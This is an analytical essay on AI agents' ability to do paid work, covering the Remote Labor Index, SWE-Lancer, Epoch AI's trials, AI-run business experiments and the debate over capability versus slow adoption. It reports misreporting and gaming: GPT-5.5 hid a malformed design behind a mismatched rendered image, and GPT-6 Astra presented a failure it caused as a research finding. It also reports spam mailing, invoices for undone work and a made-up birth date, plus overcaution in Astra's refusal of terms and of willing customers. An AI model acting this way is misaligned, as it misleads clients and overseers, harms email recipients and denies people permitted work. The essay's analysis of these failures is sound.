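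Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the three models tested, earning about $403,000, according to DX's *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?* On the public part of the benchmark, it earned $208,050 of a possible $500,800, or 42%. But TechTalks' *Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperforms GPT-4o and o1 in software engineering* (2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that it resolved only 26.2% of the coding jobs in that part, so it must have done better on the managerial decisions or on the higher-paying coding jobs. The Decoder reports that the models often found the faulty code but didn't understand the root cause. All three models are now very old, and the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

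SWE-Lancer has the same $1 million target as Suleyman's test, but it doesn't require agents to find paying customers, which they have failed to do in real businesses. Every SWE-Lancer job comes with a client who has already described the problem and agreed a price. Failing a job also doesn't stop a model from attempting the next one. Sonnet got about three in four coding jobs wrong, a record that would soon leave a freelancer with terrible reviews and no clients.

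The prices are fixed as well, so the $403,000 measures what the work used to cost, not what a model's owner could earn from it. A list of old jobs also can't reflect changes in what clients ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

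The Remote Labor Index (RLI) also uses a fixed list of jobs, but very few of them are ordinary programming. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, published it in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) describes 240 projects, for which professionals reported prices totalling $143,991. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

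Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The researchers left out physical work, teamwork, and work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, and work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end software. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

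An agent receives the brief and the input files and submits its work once. Three people then compare the submission with the professional's version, taking about 11 minutes each on average, and choose one of three ratings:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
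3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall.

The majority decides. The headline score is

automation rate = projects rated 2 or 3 / all projects.

Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every submission fails. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of submissions would agree 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%, of the time. The researchers also audited every submission marked as a success, which is a better safeguard. Outsiders can't easily check the grading, since only ten of the projects are public, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

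There is also no proper human baseline. The professional's own version counts as a success by definition, but nobody has given the same briefs to a second group of freelancers to see how often their work is as good as the first group's. They would surely score below 100%, so a model could match a typical freelancer well before its automation rate reached 100%.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent at launch was Manus, a general-purpose commercial agent, which completed six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Those six were cheaper than average and were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. The other agents completed between two and five projects, so the launch ranking meant very little.

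The score barely rose for months. In June 2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the best agents still succeeded less than 5% of the time. By 6 July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) was reporting a score of 16.1%.

The table shows selected results from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The number of projects is the automation rate multiplied by 240.

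| Agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 1.67% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |

The correct figure for Fable 5 is 15.8%, which the Center for AI Safety also gives. The earlier 16.1% was provisional. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that graders could evaluate only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The provisional figure matches 35 successes out of 218 and the revised figure matches 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 probably completed three of the 22 missing projects, though neither organisation explains the change. As of December 2026, no later model, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, seems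 to have a published score.

With 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

Some of the improvement since launch came from better conditions. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the three newest models each had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when the project needed one, and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. These changes can't explain why Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, which had the same tools and help. Fable 5 did have a higher spending limit, $150 per project compared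 with $50 for the others, but mainly because it costs more to run.

As with GDPval tasks, trying the model first saves money only if running it and checking its work costs less than the expected saving. The average project cost $600, so the expected saving with Fable 5 is 0.158 × $600, or about $95. On a $200 project, it is about $32. Mazeika and colleagues calculate a similar measure, "autoflation", which is how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if each goes to the cheapest human or AI able to complete it. But autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which a client would have to pay.

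### What goes wrong, and what has improved

At launch, the most common fault was work that wasn't good enough, which affected 45.6% of submissions. Another 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent. Many submissions had several faults. Some failures were so clear that another grader would have rejected them too. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, and in some sets of architectural images the same house looked different from one view to the next.

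One project involved changing the cut of the diamond in a client's ring. Scale AI says an agent ignored the picture of the ring and submitted images of two new ones, which didn't match each other. It concludes that agents are good at creating things from scratch but bad at complex editing and following precise instructions. This is broadly right. Agents did well on logos, sound effects, written reports and code for interactive charts, though the early successes also included separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, which is editing.

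By mid-2026, the visual work had improved most noticeably. Fable 5 produced a much better version of the ring, although its prongs still looked amateurish. Animations were smoother and in sync with the voiceover, and floor plans were more accurate. But the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not have accepted any of the three Fable 5 projects it chose to show, so work can get much better without raising the automation rate.

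GPT-5.5's bathroom design is a more worrying case. The brief called for photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The model's 3D design was crude and malformed, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't match the design. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased, and would have discovered the mismatch only when the builder needed measurements.

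An AI judge was easily fooled in this way. The Center for AI Safety adjusted the judge until its scores for older models matched those of human graders, then used it to grade newer models. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the true rate of 6.25%, and gave Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8% instead of 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Testers who rely on AI judges, as Artificial Analysis does for GDPval-AA, can therefore be fairly confident about which model is better, but much less confident about whether any model is good enough to do the work.

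### Why the same model scores 85% on tasks and 6% on projects

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI in February, compares the RLI with GDPval and APEX-Agents. The table shows the best scores at that time.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main kind of work | Research and writing | Finance, consulting and law | Design, video, audio and 3D |
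| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than it needs | Only what the project needs |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The biggest difference is probably the kind of work. RLI projects had to produce something that graders could see or hear, so most involve multimedia, which models generally handle less well than text. A typical GDPval product is a report or a spreadsheet, while an RLI project might require a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, or an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. To check an animation, an agent has to watch it rather than reread text, and Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed to notice and fix their own mistakes in this sort of work.

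File types add to the difficulty. Photoshop and Fusion 360, which many designers use, don't run on the agents' Linux computers, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes. In one early set-up, models made videos with a separate Google model that was bad at showing text, which lowered their scores.

The RLI, like GDPval, supplies everything the work requires, so missing context doesn't explain the gap. Brand and Burnham think this is less unrealistic for the RLI, since a freelancer usually starts out knowing little about the client's business. But the freelancers received only $41 on average for each old project, so they had little reason to reconstruct everything the client had told them.

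RLI also grades work differently from GDPval. Its graders know which version is the professional's, and they decide whether a client would accept the AI's. A video that stops halfway fails, however good the first half is. But this standard may not always be stricter than GDPval's. A report slightly worse than the expert's loses in GDPval, while an RLI grader might reasonably pass a logo slightly plainer than the professional's.

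Models can score low under a strict standard even when the work involves no multimedia. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark contains 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, and an attempt passes only if it satisfies 95% of the grading criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 passes 9.6%. Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so it benefits from tests that models fail, but the result suggests that better video tools alone wouldn't close the gap.

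The work that models fail at in the RLI pays less than the work in GDPval. The RLI's freelancers earned about $21 an hour on average, while Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates for GDPval work out at about $54 an hour. If work is weighted by what people pay for it, as OpenAI's charter seems to intend, an hour of tax advice counts for more than an hour of animation. A model could therefore automate only 6% of freelance projects and still do well on a large share of desk work by value.

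Brand and Burnham expected progress on all three benchmarks to come with real usefulness, mostly by letting people delegate parts of their jobs and spend more time checking the results. They also objected to the benchmarks' names, since there is far more remote labour than the RLI includes.

### Five steps at 80% each

A common explanation for low scores on whole projects is that small chances of failure add up, as they can on the checklists in APEX-Agents. Take one of the RLI projects, a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with a recorded voiceover as the only input. Suppose an agent has to plan the scenes, draw them, animate them, match them to the voiceover and export a video that plays. If it has an 80% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all five right is

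0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

An agent that looks good at every step would therefore fail two projects out of three. Scores can also jump for the same reason. An automation rate of 15.8% corresponds to five steps with a success rate of about 69% each, and raising each step to 87% would bring the automation rate to 50%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the steps fail independently. An agent that gets each of the five steps right 80% of the time could complete anywhere from none to 80% of its projects. It completes 80% if all five steps fail on the same fifth of projects, perhaps because it misunderstood the brief, and none if a different step fails on each fifth. Real agents are probably somewhere between independent failures and failing all five steps together, because one misunderstanding tends to spoil several steps.

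Agents can also go back and fix their errors. If an agent catches and repairs half of them, its chance of success rises to 90% on each step and 59% on the whole project. This is presumably why adding a second agent as a critic helped.

The RLI offers little support for the idea that compounding is the main problem. If longer projects only added more independent steps, a project with ten steps would succeed just 11% of the time when each step had an 80% chance of success, and success rates should fall steeply as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety found that they stayed flat or rose slightly. Models finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Longer projects may be fiddlier without having more places to fail. Regardless, a project's requirements seem to matter more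 than the hours a person would need.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Employers rarely need a model that can do freelance work in general, and they know much better than an outside grader what they would accept. Epoch AI has been testing whether models could do its own work, mainly research and publishing. In February its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate some of his own tasks, and every attempt failed. In one, an agent tried to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter but handled the footnotes badly. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of managing this task by the end of 2026, and then only very slowly.

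Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles. Its staff graded the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee, and 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

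They stress that 65% is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A reader who believed this would have been worse off than with no report, however many other criteria the work met.

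The second round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The benchmarks therefore hardly reflected a large difference in usefulness to one employer. Two Claude models did meet Epoch's lower standard for a contractor on the task of analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to decide when it has finished.

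The employee standard is demanding, and Epoch's staff presumably don't meet all of it in their first drafts either. The trial is small and covers a single organisation whose work is unusually open-ended. The "none" also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October report, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

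## Capability, deployment friction and market conditions

Epoch AI's staff could tell why a model's work was bad by reading it, but it is much harder to tell why an AI agent's business lost money. The agent may have made poor decisions, met obstacles that a person wouldn't face, or picked a market where almost nobody could have made a profit. People give the same three explanations for AI's modest effect on the economy so far, and it is easier to see how to separate them in one small business than in a whole country.

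### Changing one thing at a time

The hypothetical AI bookkeeper started a business with $10,000 and finished the year with $8,000. Suppose that only one thing went wrong, and that the business would otherwise have finished with $12,000. Each row of the table is a second attempt in the same town, and each column assumes a different cause of the shortfall.

| Second attempt | Capability to blame | Friction to blame | Market to blame |
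|---|---|---|---|
| A better model | $12,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| The same model, with a person clearing the blocked steps | $8,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| A competent human founder | $12,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |

The human founder meets little friction because the bank accepts a passport. A human baseline can therefore show whether market conditions caused a failure, but it can't separate missing capability from friction. Separating those two also requires one of the other two attempts.

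The helper who clears the blocked steps must do nothing else. The helper can open the bank account, but if they also suggest dropping the worst client, any improvement may be due to the helper's judgement.

Real failures often have two causes, and removing only one may change very little. The websites in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial had 11 genuine visitors in total. If a better model had raised the share of visitors who buy from 2% to 4%, the chance of no sales would have fallen only from 80% to 64%, and most testers would have seen no difference. With 1,000 visitors, the same improvement would have raised expected sales from 20 to 40. So a tester should try the better model both with and without help.

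### Better models in the same business

Simulated businesses are the easiest place to test for missing capability. Every model gets the same customers, suppliers and tools, so the market and other obstacles can't explain why one model earns more than another. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol finished the year with $9,619 on average, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, finished with $15,515.

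Evidence from real vending machines supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents made the business decisions, and staff would order goods or restock a machine for a fee when an agent asked. People were therefore already doing many of the steps that the agents were blocked from doing, but the agents still made no meaningful profit. Anthropic's office shop improved later in the year with much the same customers, so the market probably wasn't the main problem either. But Anthropic had introduced newer models and written procedures at about the same time, and nobody tested their effects separately.

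ZenML reports that the Stockholm café also changed models, and that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running it before a GPT model took over. This is a poor comparison of the two models, because Gemini's period included both the opening costs and the curious early customers. The café was still short of customers in November. A human manager might have attracted more, or the café might be in a bad location.

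### Judgement, sign-ups and advertising

Even without a second attempt, evaluators can sort a trial's problems by asking whether a competent person with the same access would have had them too.

The email blocks that Bottleneck Labs describes were mostly a result of bad judgement, not deployment friction. The Qwen agent reached its email provider's limit, bought a subscription to another service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. It then turned to invoices because the payment company would email those itself. It considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive but decided it was a legitimate sales action. The Grok agent took 373 addresses from a forum thread where people were looking for work, and one recipient complained of getting about three emails a day. Email providers set limits to prevent this kind of mailing, and would have stopped a person as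 well.

The emails are also better evidence than the 11 visitors about what the agents were selling. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and won no customers. If one email in 1,000 normally led to a sale, the chance of winning no customers would be about 6%. However, spam filters probably stopped many of the emails, and some people received several.

Sign-up forms are a much clearer case of friction. Faisal reports that when a website asked for a date of birth, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to invent one, calling it "a false statement about identity", while Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice. A human founder can enter a real date, but an agent has none, so its result depends on whether it makes one up, and a test that scores only profit will reward lying. Having a person fill in the form would remove the problem.

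GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal to accept websites' terms of service is harder to classify. Astra presumably had the skill to tick the box. Employees often accept such terms for their employers, though usually with authority to do so. The obstacle was friction if a sentence of permission from the owner would have been enough for Astra to accept, but a fault in the model if Astra would still have refused. Its refusal to serve willing customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time, was plainly a mistake, because Astra had misread the rule about delivery within 24 hours.

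Friction probably wasn't the main reason the businesses in that trial lost money. Neon completed tasks that the other two models sent to a human, but it lost the most. Bottleneck Labs had also given its seven agents bank accounts, payment systems and browsing tools that could get past CAPTCHAs, but they earned nothing from outsiders. Neither comparison is a proper test, because the models and businesses differed.

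Advertising costs are a market condition, since Google doesn't charge an agent more for a click than it charges a person. Their effect on profit depends on how many visitors the agent persuades to buy. If Fable's websites had turned clicks into purchases at the typical rate for businesses run by people, its average loss would have been about $14 instead of $203. On that estimate, advertising prices explain about 7% of the loss and the low purchase rate explains the rest. The rate was probably low partly because the websites were only three days old. The trial also ran in the Christmas season, when advertisers usually bid more for each click.

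### What the missing human baselines rule out

None of the 2026 trials in real markets included a human founder working under the same conditions for comparison. This limits what anyone can conclude from Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, in which all 15 businesses lost money.

Suppose the models were exactly as good as human founders. If 10% of human founders would have made a profit in 77 hours, there would be a 21% chance that all 15 AI businesses lost money (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). If half of human founders would have made a profit, the chance would be about one in 33,000. The chance drops below 5% only if more than about 18% of human founders would have made a profit, and nobody knows whether that many would have.

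Without human runs for comparison, the 15 losses don't show whether agents run businesses worse than people do or whether the market was to blame. Good results are also hard to interpret, since nobody has published a human run to compare with the agent in Anthropic's office.

Some conclusions don't need a human baseline. Fable outsold the other two models in the same trial, though luck may have helped, since there were so few businesses. Billing a stranger for work that hasn't been done is a bad decision even if every human founder would also have lost money.

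### Why speeding up most of a job isn't enough

The causes of a poor result also matter for whole jobs and whole economies, where AI may be excellent at some tasks and no help with others. Suppose a job takes time *T*, and AI makes a fraction *f* of it *s* times faster while leaving the rest alone. The fast part now takes *fT*/*s* and the rest still takes (1 − *f*)*T*, so

speed-up of the whole job = *T* / [(1 − *f*)*T* + *fT*/*s*] = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

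If AI makes 80% of a job ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

For example, a solicitor spends 32 hours a week on drafting and research and 8 hours in meetings with clients. AI cuts the drafting and research to 3.2 hours, so the week's work takes 11.2 hours, 71% of it in meetings. Doubling the AI's speed would save only another 1.6 hours, while halving the length of the meetings would save 4.

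The table shows how much the slow part matters.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Raising the share of tasks an AI can do from 90% to 99% nearly doubles the overall speed-up if the AI is ten times faster than a person, but multiplies it by ten if the AI is instant. A model could therefore improve for years with modest effects, then have very large effects once it could do the last few tasks.

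The formula assumes the mix of tasks stays the same. In practice, the solicitor might replace some meetings with emails, or take on more drafting because it now takes so little time. AI can also add slow work, such as checking its output, which uses up most of the savings on GDPval tasks.

The formula also gives the same result regardless of why the other 20% stays slow. The solicitor's week is 11.2 hours whether AI is unable to run the client meeting or the client refuses to talk to a machine. We should therefore expect a small overall gain whether the cause is missing capability or friction.

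### Adoption, profits and productivity in late 2026

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). The share is rising gradually and is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. All of these firms can buy the same models, so the difference must come from the firms and their work. Computing firms do a lot of the work that models are best at, and they also have staff who know how to connect a model to other software, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to capability and how much to deployment friction.

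The Census figure counts every firm equally, regardless of its size or how much it uses AI. If nine firms with five workers each don't use AI and one firm with 1,000 workers does, 10% of the firms use AI, but that one firm employs 96% of the workers. A café owner who asks a chatbot to word a job advert counts the same as an insurer that uses AI to automate claims processing.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Models had improved a great deal, so this is some evidence, though fairly weak, that better models alone don't produce profits. The survey measured only whether there was any effect, and the companies that already had one may have seen it grow. Competition can also hide real savings. If every accountancy firm halves its costs and cuts its fees by the same amount,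 clients gain and no firm reports a higher profit.

Output per hour worked in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. It makes it very unlikely that AI already does most of the economy's work, but it is consistent with many smaller effects. Suppose firms using AI account for a quarter of all working time, a tenth of that time goes on tasks suited to AI, and AI doubles the speed of those tasks. The formula then has *f* = 0.025 and *s* = 2, which gives a total gain of 1.3%. Spread over three years, that would add about 0.4 percentage points a year, which normal swings in productivity growth could easily hide. Even if AI made those tasks ten times faster, the total gain would be only 2.3%.

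Firms may also be spending time on AI now for benefits that will come later. An office that takes two months to reorganise its records for an AI agent produces less in those months, so early adoption can lower measured productivity for a while.

Freelance markets should react faster than ordinary firms, because a client can try a model on one job without dismissing anyone or changing how the company works. OpenAI's study with Upwork found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. This shows that clients are responding to AI, but it doesn't measure how much of the work AI can do. A translator who uses a model for nine-tenths of a job still appears in the figures as a human freelancer, and a client who does the whole job with a chatbot never posts it. The budgets might also be larger because the projects are larger.

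Price matters too. Ramp, a financial technology company, found in spending data from 70,000 businesses that Claude Fable 5 brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8 (Wright, 2026, *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*). Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8 in the Remote Labor Index, so these customers apparently didn't think the extra ability was worth the money for their work. Fable 5 had been on sale only since June when the data came out in August, so some firms may not have switched yet.

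Complaints about price can also be read as evidence of missing capability. Bottleneck Labs' agents cost about $133 a day to run, or roughly $49,000 a year if they run every day. A firm would pay that for a system that could do the whole job of an employee who costs $100,000 a year. If a firm finds that price too high, the system is probably doing much less than the whole job.

### Patel's case against slow diffusion

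Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that AI models "just lack the capabilities necessary for broad economic value". He made an exception for coding, where he accepted that they were already useful. He called it "cope" (slang for a comforting excuse) to say that firms get little value from AI because new technology always takes a long time to spread.

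Patel gave several reasons. The first, borrowed from the researcher Steven Byrnes, is that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy right away, and a true AGI could do whatever they do. Patel also thought that an AI worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and an employer could copy one that worked well without risking a bad hire. Finally, he said that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude less than what knowledge workers together earn, which is tens of trillions of dollars a year.

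Patel's comparison with immigrants is a good one, but it proves less than he suggests. Even an excellent surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to retrain before operating there. Immigrants also have a legal identity and a true date of birth to put on a form, which an AI lacks. But these obstacles are small compared with the value of a worker. A company with an AI that could do a $100,000 job would find somebody to fill in forms for it, so such friction can't explain a delay of many years in most office work.

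The revenue argument overstates the gap between what AI companies earn and what they could earn from knowledge work. Four orders of magnitude below $30 trillion is $3 billion, less than OpenAI alone earned in 2025. AI companies also wouldn't collect everything that knowledge workers now earn, since Patel expects competition between them to stay fierce. If AI did all $30 trillion of work for a twentieth of the price, revenue would be $1.5 trillion. That is still far more than AI companies were earning, so a weaker version of the argument holds.

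Patel had in mind the capability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that training one for each small task in each laboratory isn't worth it. Suppose the training costs $30,000 and the task takes the biologist 50 hours a year at $60 an hour. The laboratory would need ten years to get its money back, so it carries on without AI, and an outsider sees slow adoption. A new human assistant could learn the task from a colleague's explanation. By the three-way test, the cause is missing capability, although the training cost looks like friction. A model that could learn from the same explanation would remove that cost without any change to the laboratory.

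### What Patel changed his mind about

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November 2026, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. AI's rapid success in mathematics was an important reason for the change. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many well-defined problems on which a computer can check progress.

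Patel hasn't changed his mind about why uptake has been slow. Eleven days later, one of his readers objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he had spent the past year and a half arguing that models are less useful because they lack basic learning abilities. He said they were still worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but couldn't be his video editor. His new forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research, which would then supply the missing abilities, rather than on firms adopting today's models faster.

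AI companies provide some of the best evidence for his diagnosis. Their staff are keen users who understand the tools, so these companies should have less friction than almost anyone. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company's rules and habits can't have changed that much in six months, so better models were probably the main cause, though better tools around them may also have helped. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users went from using about $1,000 of AI a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. People evidently adopt a model quickly when they find it useful enough, especially if their employer pays.

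The bottleneck formula suggests that AI is also speeding up work that people lead, beyond Claude's 26%. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI probably responsible for most of the gain. Even if the 26% took no time, the rest would limit the speed-up to 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To account for most of the gain, AI would have to provide a speed-up of more than 1.5, which means removing over a third of the work. This inference fails if the 26% and METR's figure measure rather different things.

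However, these companies are also unusual in that much of their work is code, which models do best and which Patel had exempted from his argument. Their experience shows that uptake can be fast where models are capable and friction is low, but not how a hospital would behave if it had an equally capable model for its own work.

### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat AI as a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. Their argument would apply to a hospital, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they counted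 even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4, which makes the whole process only about 1.4 times faster. An even better model would save at most about five more months, while a reform that halved the length of trials would save four years.

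But a more capable AI could also help with the trials. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and a model much better at predicting which ones would work could save years without any change in the rules. The delay institutions cause therefore depends partly on how good the technology is, which the simple version of the formula leaves out.

Kapoor and colleagues also point to resistance to self-driving cars, despite their being safer than human drivers, and to bans on legal advice from AI. These are good examples of friction, because the law or public opinion stops people from using a system for work it can already do. Patel's December essay doesn't adequately account for them. But most office work has no such ban, so a firm is free to use a model to write its market research.

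The two sides also agree more than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. The agents lacked the capability for much the same kind of work that Patel says models can't yet do.

Current evidence on whole jobs supports Patel. Epoch AI supplied tasks from its own work and wanted to automate them, but no model met its standard for an employee. In the Remote Labor Index, clients had already written the briefs and agreed to pay humans for the work, but the best published score is 15.8%. Neither test left much room for organisational resistance, and there was demand for the work in both.

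For single tasks, Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger case. Models have been at least as good as professionals at many self-contained desk tasks since early 2026, yet three-quarters of American firms still don't use AI. Some of those firms have little desk work, but many write reports and prepare accounts, so the models' limitations can't be the only reason they hold back. Patel's claim that models "just" lack the capabilities is therefore weakest where it rules out other causes.

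Neither side's explanation for today's slow uptake is enough to support its prediction about future uptake. Even if missing capability explains most of the slowness now, organisations could become the main obstacle once the capability arrives, because they have never had to absorb a system that could do most of their work. If AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel now forecasts, the speed of adoption would be a fair test of both views. His December argument implies that firms will adopt it almost at once, while Kapoor and colleagues would expect a long delay.

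Legal advice could provide a smaller test much sooner. If one state bans AI from giving legal advice and a similar state allows it, the same models are available in both, so the difference in use would be a fair measure of friction. The work that clients in the permissive state still take to human lawyers would include whatever the models can't yet do.
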